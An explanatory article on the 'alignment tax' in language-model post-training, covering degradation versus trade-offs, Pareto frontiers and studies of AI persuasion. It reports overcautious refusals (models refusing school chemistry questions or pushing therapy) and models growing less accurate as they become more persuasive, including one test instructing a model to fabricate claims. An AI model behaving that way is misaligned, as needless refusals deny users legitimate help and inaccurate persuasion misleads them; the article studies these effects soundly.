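# When post-training for one desirable trait degrades another in language models

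## What post-training changes, and when one trait counts as degraded

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, then train it again on far less material to answer questions, follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or keep a friendly tone. This second phase, called post-training, usually achieves what the developers wanted, but it often also degrades a trait they didn't mean to change, such as reasoning, factual accuracy or calibration (the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right). Such a loss is best known as an "alignment tax". Researchers disagree about how large these losses are and whether better training could avoid them, partly because they use one term for several different claims.

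### From text predictor to assistant

Pre-training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in a document. For example, after "The capital of France is", "Paris" should be likely. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was pre-trained on about 6 trillion tokens, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

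A pre-trained model holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with GPT-3, OpenAI's pre-trained model of the time. The prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, a plausible continuation of a web page that begins that way. InstructGPT, the post-trained version, wrote the story.

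Post-training mainly uses four methods. One of them, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example answers. For example, someone writes a good frog story, and training raises the probability that the model produces that story in response to the request.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses judgments instead of examples. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. The developers used these rankings to train a reward model to predict how highly a person would rate an answer. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

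Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same sort of comparison, such as a lively frog story paired with a dull one, without a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no human ratings. For the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", the model receives a reward for answering 408 and nothing for any other answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifiable reward as the output of a simple deterministic function, usually binary, that depends only on the outcome.

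Most recent models go through several post-training stages. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, was trained on 22.4 terabytes of pre-training text, then on 939,000 examples for SFT, 378,000 for DPO and 29,900 for RLVR. The order varies. Apertus 1.5, another open model, puts reinforcement learning before DPO, and one branch of Olmo 3 goes straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, as *Represented but misread* (2026) describes. Post-training can also take little computation for the change it makes. InstructGPT's took under 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

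### The penalty for drifting

RLHF does not simply push the reward model's score as high as it will go. The usual objective, in the notation of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, r the reward model's score, π the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far π has drifted from π_ref. It is the average, over answers sampled from π, of the logarithm of the probability π gives the answer divided by the probability π_ref gives it. If the two models assign identical probabilities, the divergence is zero. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes the divergence.

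The main reason for penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point, as *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) explains, is that the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from. A high score on a very different answer may mean very little.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reproduces the exact solution to this objective. In the ideal trained model, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model gave two answers equal probability and the reward model scores one of them one point higher, the ideal model is about 2.7 times as likely to give the higher-scoring answer when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. DPO builds on the same solution, so the starting model also anchors DPO training.

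This formula doesn't include accuracy. If a true answer and a false one started out equally likely, promoting either incurs the same penalty, so only the reward model's scores determine which one training favors. The penalty therefore limits how far the model moves without protecting any particular trait. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 100 times its default on their smallest model, it did not fully recover the scores it had lost on two reading tests, and the reward dropped sharply. Some developers barely use the penalty. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set the coefficient at 0.001, which typically subtracted less than a tenth of a point from the reward, and suspected that they could have left the penalty out.

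### Three claims that share a name

A trait, for present purposes, is a behavior as measured by a stated test. The test matters more than one might expect. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, examined grammar in 101 languages using pairs of sentences that differ in one inflection. One of their tests checks whether the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Another asks the model outright which sentence is correct. For Llama 3 8B, post-training lowered the average score on the probability test from 80.9 to 79.2 percent and raised it on the question from 54.5 to 57.3. "Llama's grammar got worse" is therefore not yet a claim anyone can check. (The question also tests the ability to follow an instruction, which post-training is supposed to improve.)

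Degradation is the weakest claim, that the model scores lower on a given test of a trait than it did before the training run. Comparing the two versions of the model on that one test is enough to show it. InstructGPT provides clear examples on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP. In SQuADv2 the passage sometimes lacks the answer, and DROP requires some counting and arithmetic. The scores below are for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, and measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

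| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pre-training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, worked examples in the prompt | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, worked examples in the prompt | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |

A trade-off is a much stronger claim. It means that no available training method can raise one trait without lowering the other. The claim is therefore about the best models anyone can train, those that no other model can beat on one trait while at least matching them on the other. A single counterexample refutes it, and the last column of the table comes close to providing one. When Ouyang and colleagues interleaved the RLHF updates with further training on ordinary pre-training text, the SQuADv2 drop in the first row disappeared, and how much people liked the answers changed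 little. The bottom row, DROP without examples, hardly changed, so the question stayed open there. The failure of one remedy is weak evidence for a trade-off, since the heavier KL penalty failed on tests where mixing in pre-training text worked well. The claim also depends on which training methods exist at the time, so a trade-off that was unavoidable in 2022 may be avoidable now.

Unlike the other conflicts, a conflict of definition can be proved from the definitions alone. Suppose a model is asked questions about a passage, and one measure is the share of questions it answers, while another is the share on which it avoids giving a wrong answer. If the passage does not answer one of the questions, any answer to that question is wrong, and declining to answer lowers the first measure. No model can therefore get full marks on both, however well it is trained. The only way to remove the conflict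 is to change the measures.

Measures in real tests often come close to conflicting by definition. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, counts "I have no comment" as true but not informative. The large RLHF model in the table's middle column gave true answers 75.5 percent of the time, and answers both true and informative 75.2 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues then instructed the same model to reply "I have no comment" unless certain. Without further training, its share of true answers rose to 94.4 percent, while its share of answers both true and informative fell to 58.8 percent. A model that knew every answer would score 100 percent on both measures, so the tension comes from gaps in the model's knowledge rather than from the definitions.

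### The chemistry lesson

Suppose developers train a model to refuse questions about weapons, and it then refuses to explain to a pupil why potassium reacts violently with water. Which of the three is this?

When a model refuses school questions after a training run, the refusals are almost certainly degradation. This is easy to check by asking the model from before the run the same questions. If the earlier model also refuses them, the training run did not cause the refusals.

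Whether a degradation reflects a trade-off is less obvious. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their RLHF models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. Replying "I can't answer that" to a harmful request scores well and is easy to learn. Their data made this worse because the crowdworkers who tried to provoke the model picked the more harmful of two answers, so the model learned what to avoid but not how to reply well to such requests. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem, and to that extent there was no trade-off.

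Some of the trade-off would probably remain, though. A student and a bomb-maker can ask the same question about oxidizers, and a model given only the question has to treat them alike. For such questions, the trade-off lasts until the model has more information about who is asking.

Helpfulness and safety conflict by definition only if the tests define them that way. If the safety test fails any answer that discusses oxidizers and the helpfulness test fails any refusal, a model must fail one of them on any question about oxidizers that appears in both. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) avoid this conflict in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* by defining a helpful model as one that attempts the task as long as doing so is not harmful. On balance, the chemistry refusals look like ordinary degradation that is mostly repairable, with a small remainder that reflects a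 real trade-off.

### Where "alignment tax" comes from

The term *alignment tax* predates the experiments. Wiktionary traces it to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The EA Forum still defines it broadly, as any disadvantage of making an AI system aligned rather than unaligned, including extra development time and lost ability.

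Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic, measured this mostly without retraining. They placed a 4,600-word prompt of 14 conversations with a polite and accurate assistant before programming problems. Small models did worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a test of word prediction, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size, but the formatting of the test affected scores far more.

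Ouyang and colleagues then applied the term to the InstructGPT losses. They wanted a low tax because a high one gives people an incentive to use more capable unaligned models. A month later Bai and colleagues reported "alignment bonuses". Their small models lost ability across a wide range of tests after RLHF, but their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt had no worked examples and stayed level when it had some. This pattern fits better instruction-following at least as well as it fits greater ability.

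Large models can also get worse at some tasks after RLHF, as the InstructGPT results show. With examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered SQuADv2 scores by about 11 and 10 points for the two smaller models and by about 18 for the largest. Both groups also tested common-sense sentence completion with HellaSwag. Bai and colleagues' large models improved, while InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter model fell from 78.1 to 74.3 percent before the repair. The two groups used different data and training recipes, which evidently mattered as well as size.

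Researchers have since applied the term to more than benchmark scores. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses it for losses in reasoning, calibration and output diversity.

### Before minus after

Degradation is now defined as the drop in a model's score after training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the drop on a set of general tests by subtracting the score after safety training from the score before it. Chen and Jumelet do the same for grammar. A positive difference counts as a tax. This definition is a sensible starting point and settles whether degradation occurred, but it leaves out a good deal.

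Chen and Jumelet compared Google's Gemma 4 31B before and after post-training on the same test items. The model went from right to wrong on 14.5 percent of them and from wrong to right on 2.9 percent. The net drop of 11.6 points hides some of the losses because the gains offset them. On one of the lost items, the post-trained model prefers the ungrammatical sentence "Many details remains to be worked out."

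The significance of a loss also depends on the score that guessing would get. Guessing gets half of a two-way test right, so the same drop in points removes a larger share of above-chance performance from a score of 60 percent than from 99 percent. Chen and Jumelet therefore divide each loss by the distance between the original score and 50 percent. Gemma 3 27B lost 3.0 points in English and 7.9 in Hebrew, or about 6 percent and 19 percent of its above-chance performance in each language.

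On the same corrected scale, the average tax for the largest model in each of six families ranged from 1.4 to 30.9 percent, so post-training probably doesn't impose a fixed tax. Chen and Jumelet could not explain the variation because the developers had not disclosed their recipes. Part of the variation may be an artifact, since they scored the original models on raw text and the post-trained ones inside a chat format.

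"Before" is also ambiguous. On DROP with worked examples, a 175-billion-parameter model whose only post-training was SFT scored 35.85, slightly above GPT-3, so RLHF appears to have caused the loss in the table. Without examples, SFT alone lowered the score from 27.53 to 15.79. Some of that drop may reflect a change in answer style more than a loss of skill, because the scoring rewards overlap with a short reference answer and a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points.

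The subtraction also doesn't identify what caused the drop. Sun and colleagues list several possible causes, including badly chosen data, poorly specified objectives and the sensitivity of the tests themselves. The subtraction also leaves out the target trait, the one the developers set out to raise. Two training runs that each lower a reasoning score by five points have the same tax, even if one halves the rate of harmful answers and the other leaves it unchanged.

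## The Pareto frontier and what a single score hides

Judging whether a loss was worth it requires looking at both traits together. Suppose a developer wants a warmer chatbot and trains five versions with different recipes. The scores below are fictional. Warmth is how friendly readers find the answers, and accuracy is the share of factual questions the chatbot gets right. Both run from 0 to 1, and a "point" means 0.01. The last three columns apply rules explained later.

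| Version | Warmth | Accuracy | Plain average | 0.8 weight on accuracy | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.600 | 0.780 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.730 | 0.808 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.700 | 0.760 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.755 | 0.758 | 0.15 |

### Dominance

One model dominates another if it scores at least as well on every trait and strictly better on at least one. Writing $s_i(x)$ for the score of model x on trait i, x dominates y when

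$$s_i(x) \ge s_i(y)\ \text{for every } i \quad\text{and}\quad s_j(x) > s_j(y)\ \text{for at least one } j.$$

The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other available model dominates. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) uses the same definition for language models trained on several objectives at once.

B and C are equally warm, but B is 6 points more accurate, so B dominates C. No version dominates any of the other four, so A, B, E and D form the frontier. Warmth rises and accuracy falls at each step in that order.

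Dominance assumes only that a higher score is better on each trait. We can apply it without knowing how many points of accuracy a point of warmth is worth, or even whether the two scales are comparable. Because it assumes so little, it often can't identify a single best option. Here it rules out C but doesn't rank the remaining four.

The Pareto frontier rules out fewer models as the number of traits grows, because a model that is the best at any one trait stays on the frontier however bad it is at the rest. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proposes treating all undominated models jointly as the top of a leaderboard, but acknowledges that there may be many. With only two measures, the frontier can be small. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares AI agents on accuracy and cost, found that on average less than a third of the tested models were on it.

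### Weighted sums

The usual way to force a decision is a weighted sum. Give warmth a weight w between 0 and 1, give accuracy the rest, and rank the versions by

$$w \cdot \text{warmth} + (1-w)\cdot \text{accuracy}.$$

The plain average (w = 0.5) ranks D first with a score of 0.80, although D is 20 points less accurate than A. With a weight of 0.8 on accuracy, B comes first with 0.808 and D comes last, below even the dominated version C.

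Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on the scales. Warmth varies by 60 points across the five versions and accuracy by only 20, so warmth mostly determines the ranking in a plain average. If we rescale the scores so that the worst version on each trait gets 0 and the best gets 1, the plain average of the same results ranks B first with 0.65 and gives D only 0.50.

Real rankings also move when the weights do. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran ten models through 48,540 simulated conversations and scored how often each one avoided harmful behavior. When every conversation counts equally, GPT-5.6 Luna is second and Claude Sonnet 5 is fourth. When each of the underlying benchmarks counts equally, they swap places. (Less than a point separates second from fourth in that version, so I wouldn't read much into either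 order.)

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that training on a weighted sum of two objectives, which adds their updates in fixed proportions, can also miss a change to the model that would have improved both.

### The version that no weighting picks

E is on the frontier, yet no weighted sum ever ranks it first. E beats B when

$$0.75w + 0.76(1-w) > 0.60w + 0.86(1-w),$$

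which works out to w above 0.40. The same calculation against D requires w below about 0.29. No weight satisfies both. As w rises from 0 to 1, the winner is A up to about 0.12, then B up to about 0.35, and D from there on.

No weighted sum of warmth and accuracy can pick E, because the frontier dents inward there. At E's warmth of 0.75, a straight line from B to D passes through an accuracy of 0.78, but E's accuracy is 0.76. Researchers call a point "supported" if some weighted sum can pick it, so E is unsupported.

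In *Which Model for Which Role?*, Xie, He and colleagues (2026) tried every way of assigning ten language models to the two roles in a question-answering system, and measured the quality and cost of all 100 combinations. Fifteen were on the Pareto frontier, but nine of those were unsupported, meaning that no weighted sum of quality and cost would rank them first.

Someone who wants a chatbot without a serious weakness has a good reason to choose E, and a different rule does find it. Take the best score anyone achieved on each trait, here 0.90 for both, and call that pair the ideal point. Then choose the version whose worst shortfall from the ideal point is smallest. This is a Chebyshev rule, which *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) writes in general as minimizing

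$$\max_i\ \lambda_i\,|s_i(x) - z_i|,$$

where z is the ideal point and the λs are weights, all equal to 1 here. E falls short by 0.15 on warmth and 0.14 on accuracy, so its worst shortfall is 0.15. D's is 0.20 and B's is 0.30. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses a weighted version of the rule to improve the software that surrounds an AI agent, so that a change which improves one objective by giving up the other doesn't get through.

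The Chebyshev rule needs a tie-breaker, because it gives B and C the same score of 0.30 even though B dominates C. Adding a version that nobody would choose can also change which version the rule picks. If we add a sixth version with a warmth of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.40, the ideal warmth rises to 1.00. E's worst shortfall then grows to 0.25 while D's stays at 0.20, so the rule picks D instead of E.

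One could also argue that E isn't worth having. Sending each user to B or D by coin toss gives an average warmth of 0.75 and an average accuracy of 0.78, which beats E. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that choosing at random between two systems gives the weighted average of their scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* draws its frontiers as convex hulls for this reason.

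This argument works well for cost, since whoever pays the bill only cares about the total. It is weaker for a chatbot, because no user gets the average. The coin toss produces fewer wrong answers overall, but half of the users get an assistant that is fairly cool in tone, and the other half get one that is wrong 30 percent of the time.

### Measuring a whole frontier

Some training methods produce a whole range of versions, and comparing two such methods means comparing two frontiers. The standard measure is hypervolume, which for two traits is the area that the frontier covers from some reference point. Each version covers the rectangle between the reference point and its own scores, and overlaps count once. From the origin, the five versions cover

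$$0.30(0.90) + 0.30(0.86) + 0.15(0.76) + 0.15(0.70) = 0.747.$$

C adds nothing to the area because its rectangle lies inside B's. The area grows whenever we add a version that no existing version matches or beats on both traits, which is a good property for a summary.

But hypervolume is also a single score, and it loses information in much the same way. A single chatbot with a warmth of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.83 has the same hypervolume as the original set, 0.747. A developer who needs an accuracy of at least 0.85 could use A or B from that set, but not this chatbot. Swapping every version's warmth and accuracy also leaves the hypervolume unchanged.

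Dents in the frontier barely change the hypervolume. Removing E reduces the area by 0.009, or about 1 percent. Xie and colleagues found the same on real data, where the six supported combinations kept over 99.9 percent of the hypervolume after the other nine of the fifteen options were removed.

The choice of reference point affects the result more than one might expect. Measured from a warmth of 0.30 and an accuracy of 0.70, the lowest scores on the frontier, the total area is 0.057. E now accounts for 16 percent of it, and the two extremes, A and D, contribute nothing.

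### Along the frontier, inside it and beyond it

Suppose A is the chatbot before any warmth training, and versions B, C and D have lost 4, 10 and 20 points of accuracy. B is as warm as C, so C lies inside the frontier, having lost 6 more points than B for no extra warmth. D is on the frontier because no other version is as warm with a smaller loss of accuracy. Ranking the versions by accuracy loss alone would hide this difference and place C above D. The frontier doesn't show whether D's warmth is worth losing 20 points of accuracy.

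A better recipe can also push the frontier outward. A new version with warmth of 0.80 and accuracy of 0.88 would dominate B, C and E. Mixing pre-training text into InstructGPT's training came close to this for one reading test.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) found several of these patterns in real models. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, they paired helpfulness with a second trait and trained a separate model at each of several weightings of the two.

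- With correctness as the second trait, both scores rose at every weighting. In one case correctness went from 0.636 to 0.706 and helpfulness from 0.621 to 0.702. The starting model was well inside the frontier, and there was nothing to trade yet.
- With concision, the models moved along a frontier. Low weights on helpfulness favored short answers and high weights favored helpful ones.
- With truthfulness, every trained model scored below the starting model on truthfulness, whatever the weighting.

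At least some of the apparently severe conflict in the truthfulness result came from the way the trained models generated text. They had started to give rambling, repetitive answers of up to about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with repetition suppressed, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15.

An observed frontier holds only for the models, data and methods tested. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly, using nine established ways of combining the three rewards and one of their own. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, eight of the ten methods improved concision and clarity but reduced accuracy. On Qwen3-1.7B, a slightly larger model from the next generation, eight of the ten improved all three. Someone who saw only the first results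 would probably conclude that accuracy and concision conflict.

An observed frontier is a lower bound on what is possible. Small gaps in test scores can be noise, and a flawed scorer can distort the whole frontier. Lee and colleagues found that one harmlessness scorer rewarded models for refusing to discuss the health benefits of yogurt.

### The case for one number, and against it

A developer usually has to release one model. Choosing B over D means deciding that 16 points of accuracy are worth more than 30 points of warmth, even if nobody says so. On this view, using a weighted sum is better than leaving the choice to taste because it makes an unavoidable judgment explicit.

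In reinforcement learning, David Silver and colleagues have defended a strong version of this position. They hold that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time", and attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes and disputes this view. Their critics accept part of it: according to *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), objectives can in principle be combined in advance if the user's preferences are known exactly, but this becomes a problem when the preferences are uncertain or nobody can state them.

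A single score sometimes hides very little. Of the ten models in the ImpactBench results, GPT-5.6 Terra has the highest overall score both for helpful behavior and for avoiding harm, so it ranks first however the two are weighted.

A choice implies some rule, but that rule need not be a weighted sum. If the developer is using a weighted sum, choosing B implies a weight on warmth of between about 0.12 and 0.35. Choosing E is inconsistent with every fixed weight, yet it is a reasonable choice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites proofs that some problems with several objectives cannot be reduced to a single reward.

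The stronger objection is that, once the developer has chosen, a single score hides the trade-off from readers. A reader who learns only that D scored 0.80 can't tell it from a chatbot that scored 0.80 on both traits, or from one that scored 0.70 on warmth and 0.90 on accuracy. The total also hides the weights, which may not suit the reader. A nurse checking a dose might give accuracy a weight of 0.8, which would make B the better choice. The nurse could quickly redo the ranking with both trait scores, but would wrongly pick D if given only the totals of 0.80 for D and 0.73 for B.

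Models with nearly equal overall scores can differ on individual traits. In ImpactBench's public labels, GPT-5.6 Luna gets 0.71 overall and Claude Sonnet 5 gets 0.69. Sonnet is graded higher for avoiding sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy), with a B against Luna's B-minus, but lower for avoiding unsafe advice, with a C-plus against Luna's B. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), configurations of an AI agent with similar overall averages differed by 31 percentage points on clarity.

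Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that fixing the objectives' weights early leaves the trade-off to the wrong people. Engineers have to guess what users or governments want and how changing the weights will change behavior. Preferences also shift over time, and the system then needs retraining.

Their example of what gets lost is a robot that breaks a vase. With one combined score, the only explanation is that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. Separate scores might show that swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 percent, and the owner can then judge whether avoiding that risk justified breaking the vase.

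In one case, a single score led to a worse result. Engineers trained a controller for a vehicle clutch on one reward that combined speed and smoothness, and it worked acceptably. A later study tried several ways of weighting the two and found better controllers.

A developer can still use a weighted sum to decide. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* recommends stating the formula and reporting every objective for every model, so that others can propose a different trade-off. This takes almost no extra work once the tests have been run, and it answers most of the complaints above. It doesn't answer the objection that some values cannot be traded off against others at all. The paper acknowledges that many philosophers hold this view and that most of machine learning is incompatible with it.

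### Minimum thresholds

A compromise is to set a minimum for one trait and maximize the other. If accuracy must be at least 0.75, the warmest version is E. Changing the minimum can select any of the four versions on the frontier, including any that sit in a dent. *MultiRisk* (2025) applies this method to language models by maximizing helpfulness subject to limits on two kinds of harm and on uncertainty.

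Setting a floor still involves a value judgment, but people can argue about "at least 75 percent of answers correct" without knowing any formula. A floor is also closer to how people think when they refuse to trade away accuracy below a certain level.

The rule's main weakness is that a small change in the floor can cause a large drop in warmth. Raising the floor from 0.76 to 0.77 switches the choice from E to B, which lowers warmth by 15 points. The rule also ignores any accuracy above the floor. With a floor of 0.80, B and C tie on warmth, so the rule needs a tie-breaker to avoid choosing the dominated one.

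The extreme form is a strict order of priority. *SPA* (2025), for example, puts harmlessness first and helpfulness second. Ranking the five chatbots this way, with accuracy first, selects A, which is 4 points more accurate than B but half as warm.

Hayes and colleagues also warn against stopping at the first acceptable result, because it can be arbitrarily far from the best available. For example, a developer who wanted a warmth of at least 0.60 and an accuracy of at least 0.75 and trained C first would have met both requirements and might never have trained B.

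## Persuasiveness and factual accuracy

The five chatbots above were fictional, but researchers have measured persuasiveness and accuracy together in real conversations. The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. It found that methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, but several of its results suggest that a persuasive model doesn't have to be less accurate.

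### How they scored persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in the UK with 76,977 participants (42,357 individuals, some of whom took part more than once). Most participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a language model, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 positions, and instructed each model to argue for the position it was given. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

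The persuasive effect is the average final rating of these participants minus that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If the control group averages 50 and these participants average 58, the effect is 8 points.

To score accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract every checkable claim, 466,769 in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100, and claims above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's. That is high, but all the sampled messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so it is less clear how well the scoring works on other models' messages.

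Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. With this measure, a model that makes only one claim gets a perfect score if that claim is true, and the percentage can fall even when the number of true claims rises.

### Imitation and selection

The researchers tried two ways of making a model more persuasive. One was SFT on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, so that the model would imitate them.

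The other used a reward model, a copy of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the top one. Hackenburg and colleagues count this as post-training, even though the reward model only selects among replies and isn't used to update the persuading model's parameters, as it would be in RLHF.

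They tested both methods, separately and together, on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. With only generic chat training, these models had an average persuasive effect of 7.3 points. The table shows changes from this baseline in percentage points.

| Added training | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
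| Both, if the effects add up | +2.58 | +2.67 |

The first two rows are measured effects, and the third is their sum. Adding the persuasion effects is reasonable because Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant interaction between the two methods. If the accuracy effects also add up, the combined version is more persuasive and more accurate than both the starting model and the version with the reward model alone.

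The reward model therefore reduced accuracy, but the starting model probably did not have the best achievable trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. The two traits still conflict among the better versions. Adding the reward model after imitation training raises persuasion by about 2.3 points and lowers accuracy by about 2.2 points.

Training the Llama models to copy persuasive conversations also made them more accurate. A likely reason is that many of those conversations came from GPT-4o, a stronger model.

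Training a model to imitate persuasive writing can increase its persuasiveness in other settings too. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people in the United States read short political texts. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on persuasive arguments raised readers' average change in attitude from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments, with a variant of DPO, had almost no effect.

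The comparison was unusual because the researchers had first trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing to write persuasive text, and such a model may be easy to improve on. GPT-4's arguments also did no better than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the much larger effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found in conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so nobody knows whether the model became less accurate as it became more persuasive.

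### A bigger loss from ordinary updates

The reward model made commercial models, which already had extensive post-training, only 0.63 points more persuasive on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies may have been too similar for the reward model's choice among them to make much difference.

Developers' own updates had far larger effects. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The researchers treat the two versions as the same size, so they attribute the difference to post-training. But OpenAI had not disclosed what it changed, and may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive. The comparison is good evidence that an update can shift both traits a lot, but it doesn't establish which part of the update was responsible.

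Newer and larger models weren't reliably more accurate either. In the second experiment, more than 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama model. The share for the much older GPT-3.5 was about 13 percentage points lower than for GPT-4.5.

When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same chat training, however, the larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. Each tenfold increase in pre-training computation added about 1.8 points of persuasion. At least in that range, a developer could get more of both traits by using a bigger model.

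### Saying more

Evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that more persuasive models are less accurate because of the number of claims they make. The study found little support for the idea that false claims are more convincing because a model can invent whatever the argument needs.

Each conversation used one of eight randomly assigned prompts, including ones that called for storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective prompt, which called for facts and evidence, had a persuasive effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a prompt that simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness that the experimental conditions could explain.

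When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted for facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10 with other prompts, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. If we round the counts to 10 and 25, accurate claims rose from about 8 to 15 or 16, while inaccurate ones rose from about 2 to 9 or 10, so only about half of the extra claims were accurate. Presumably the model used its most reliable claims first and then had to use weaker ones.

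The researchers also tested the suspicion by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary request for facts, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points, while persuasion fell by a statistically insignificant 0.73 points. The test is weak because the instruction barely changed how often the model was wrong, and a model that made up half of its claims might have been more or less persuasive.

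A second analysis compared all the experimental conditions using a regression of roughly this form:

$$\text{attitude change} = a + b \cdot \text{total claims} + c \cdot \text{inaccurate claims}$$

Since the total number of claims is held constant, c measures how persuasiveness changes when a false claim replaces a true one. It would be positive if false claims were more persuasive than true ones. None of the three experiments found a significantly positive c.

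On this evidence, inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making more claims than a source of persuasive power. But this explanation fits the prompts better than it fits the reward model. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models, which at 0.30 points per claim accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points of persuasion it gained. Each extra claim may matter more for a model that makes few of them, but some other quality of the chosen replies probably contributed too.

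The combined effect of these methods is more worrying than their individual effects. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent.

### Newer models and expert humans

A follow-up study supports the link between claims and persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The AI beat these debaters by 4.6 points. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed. Under those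 limits, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

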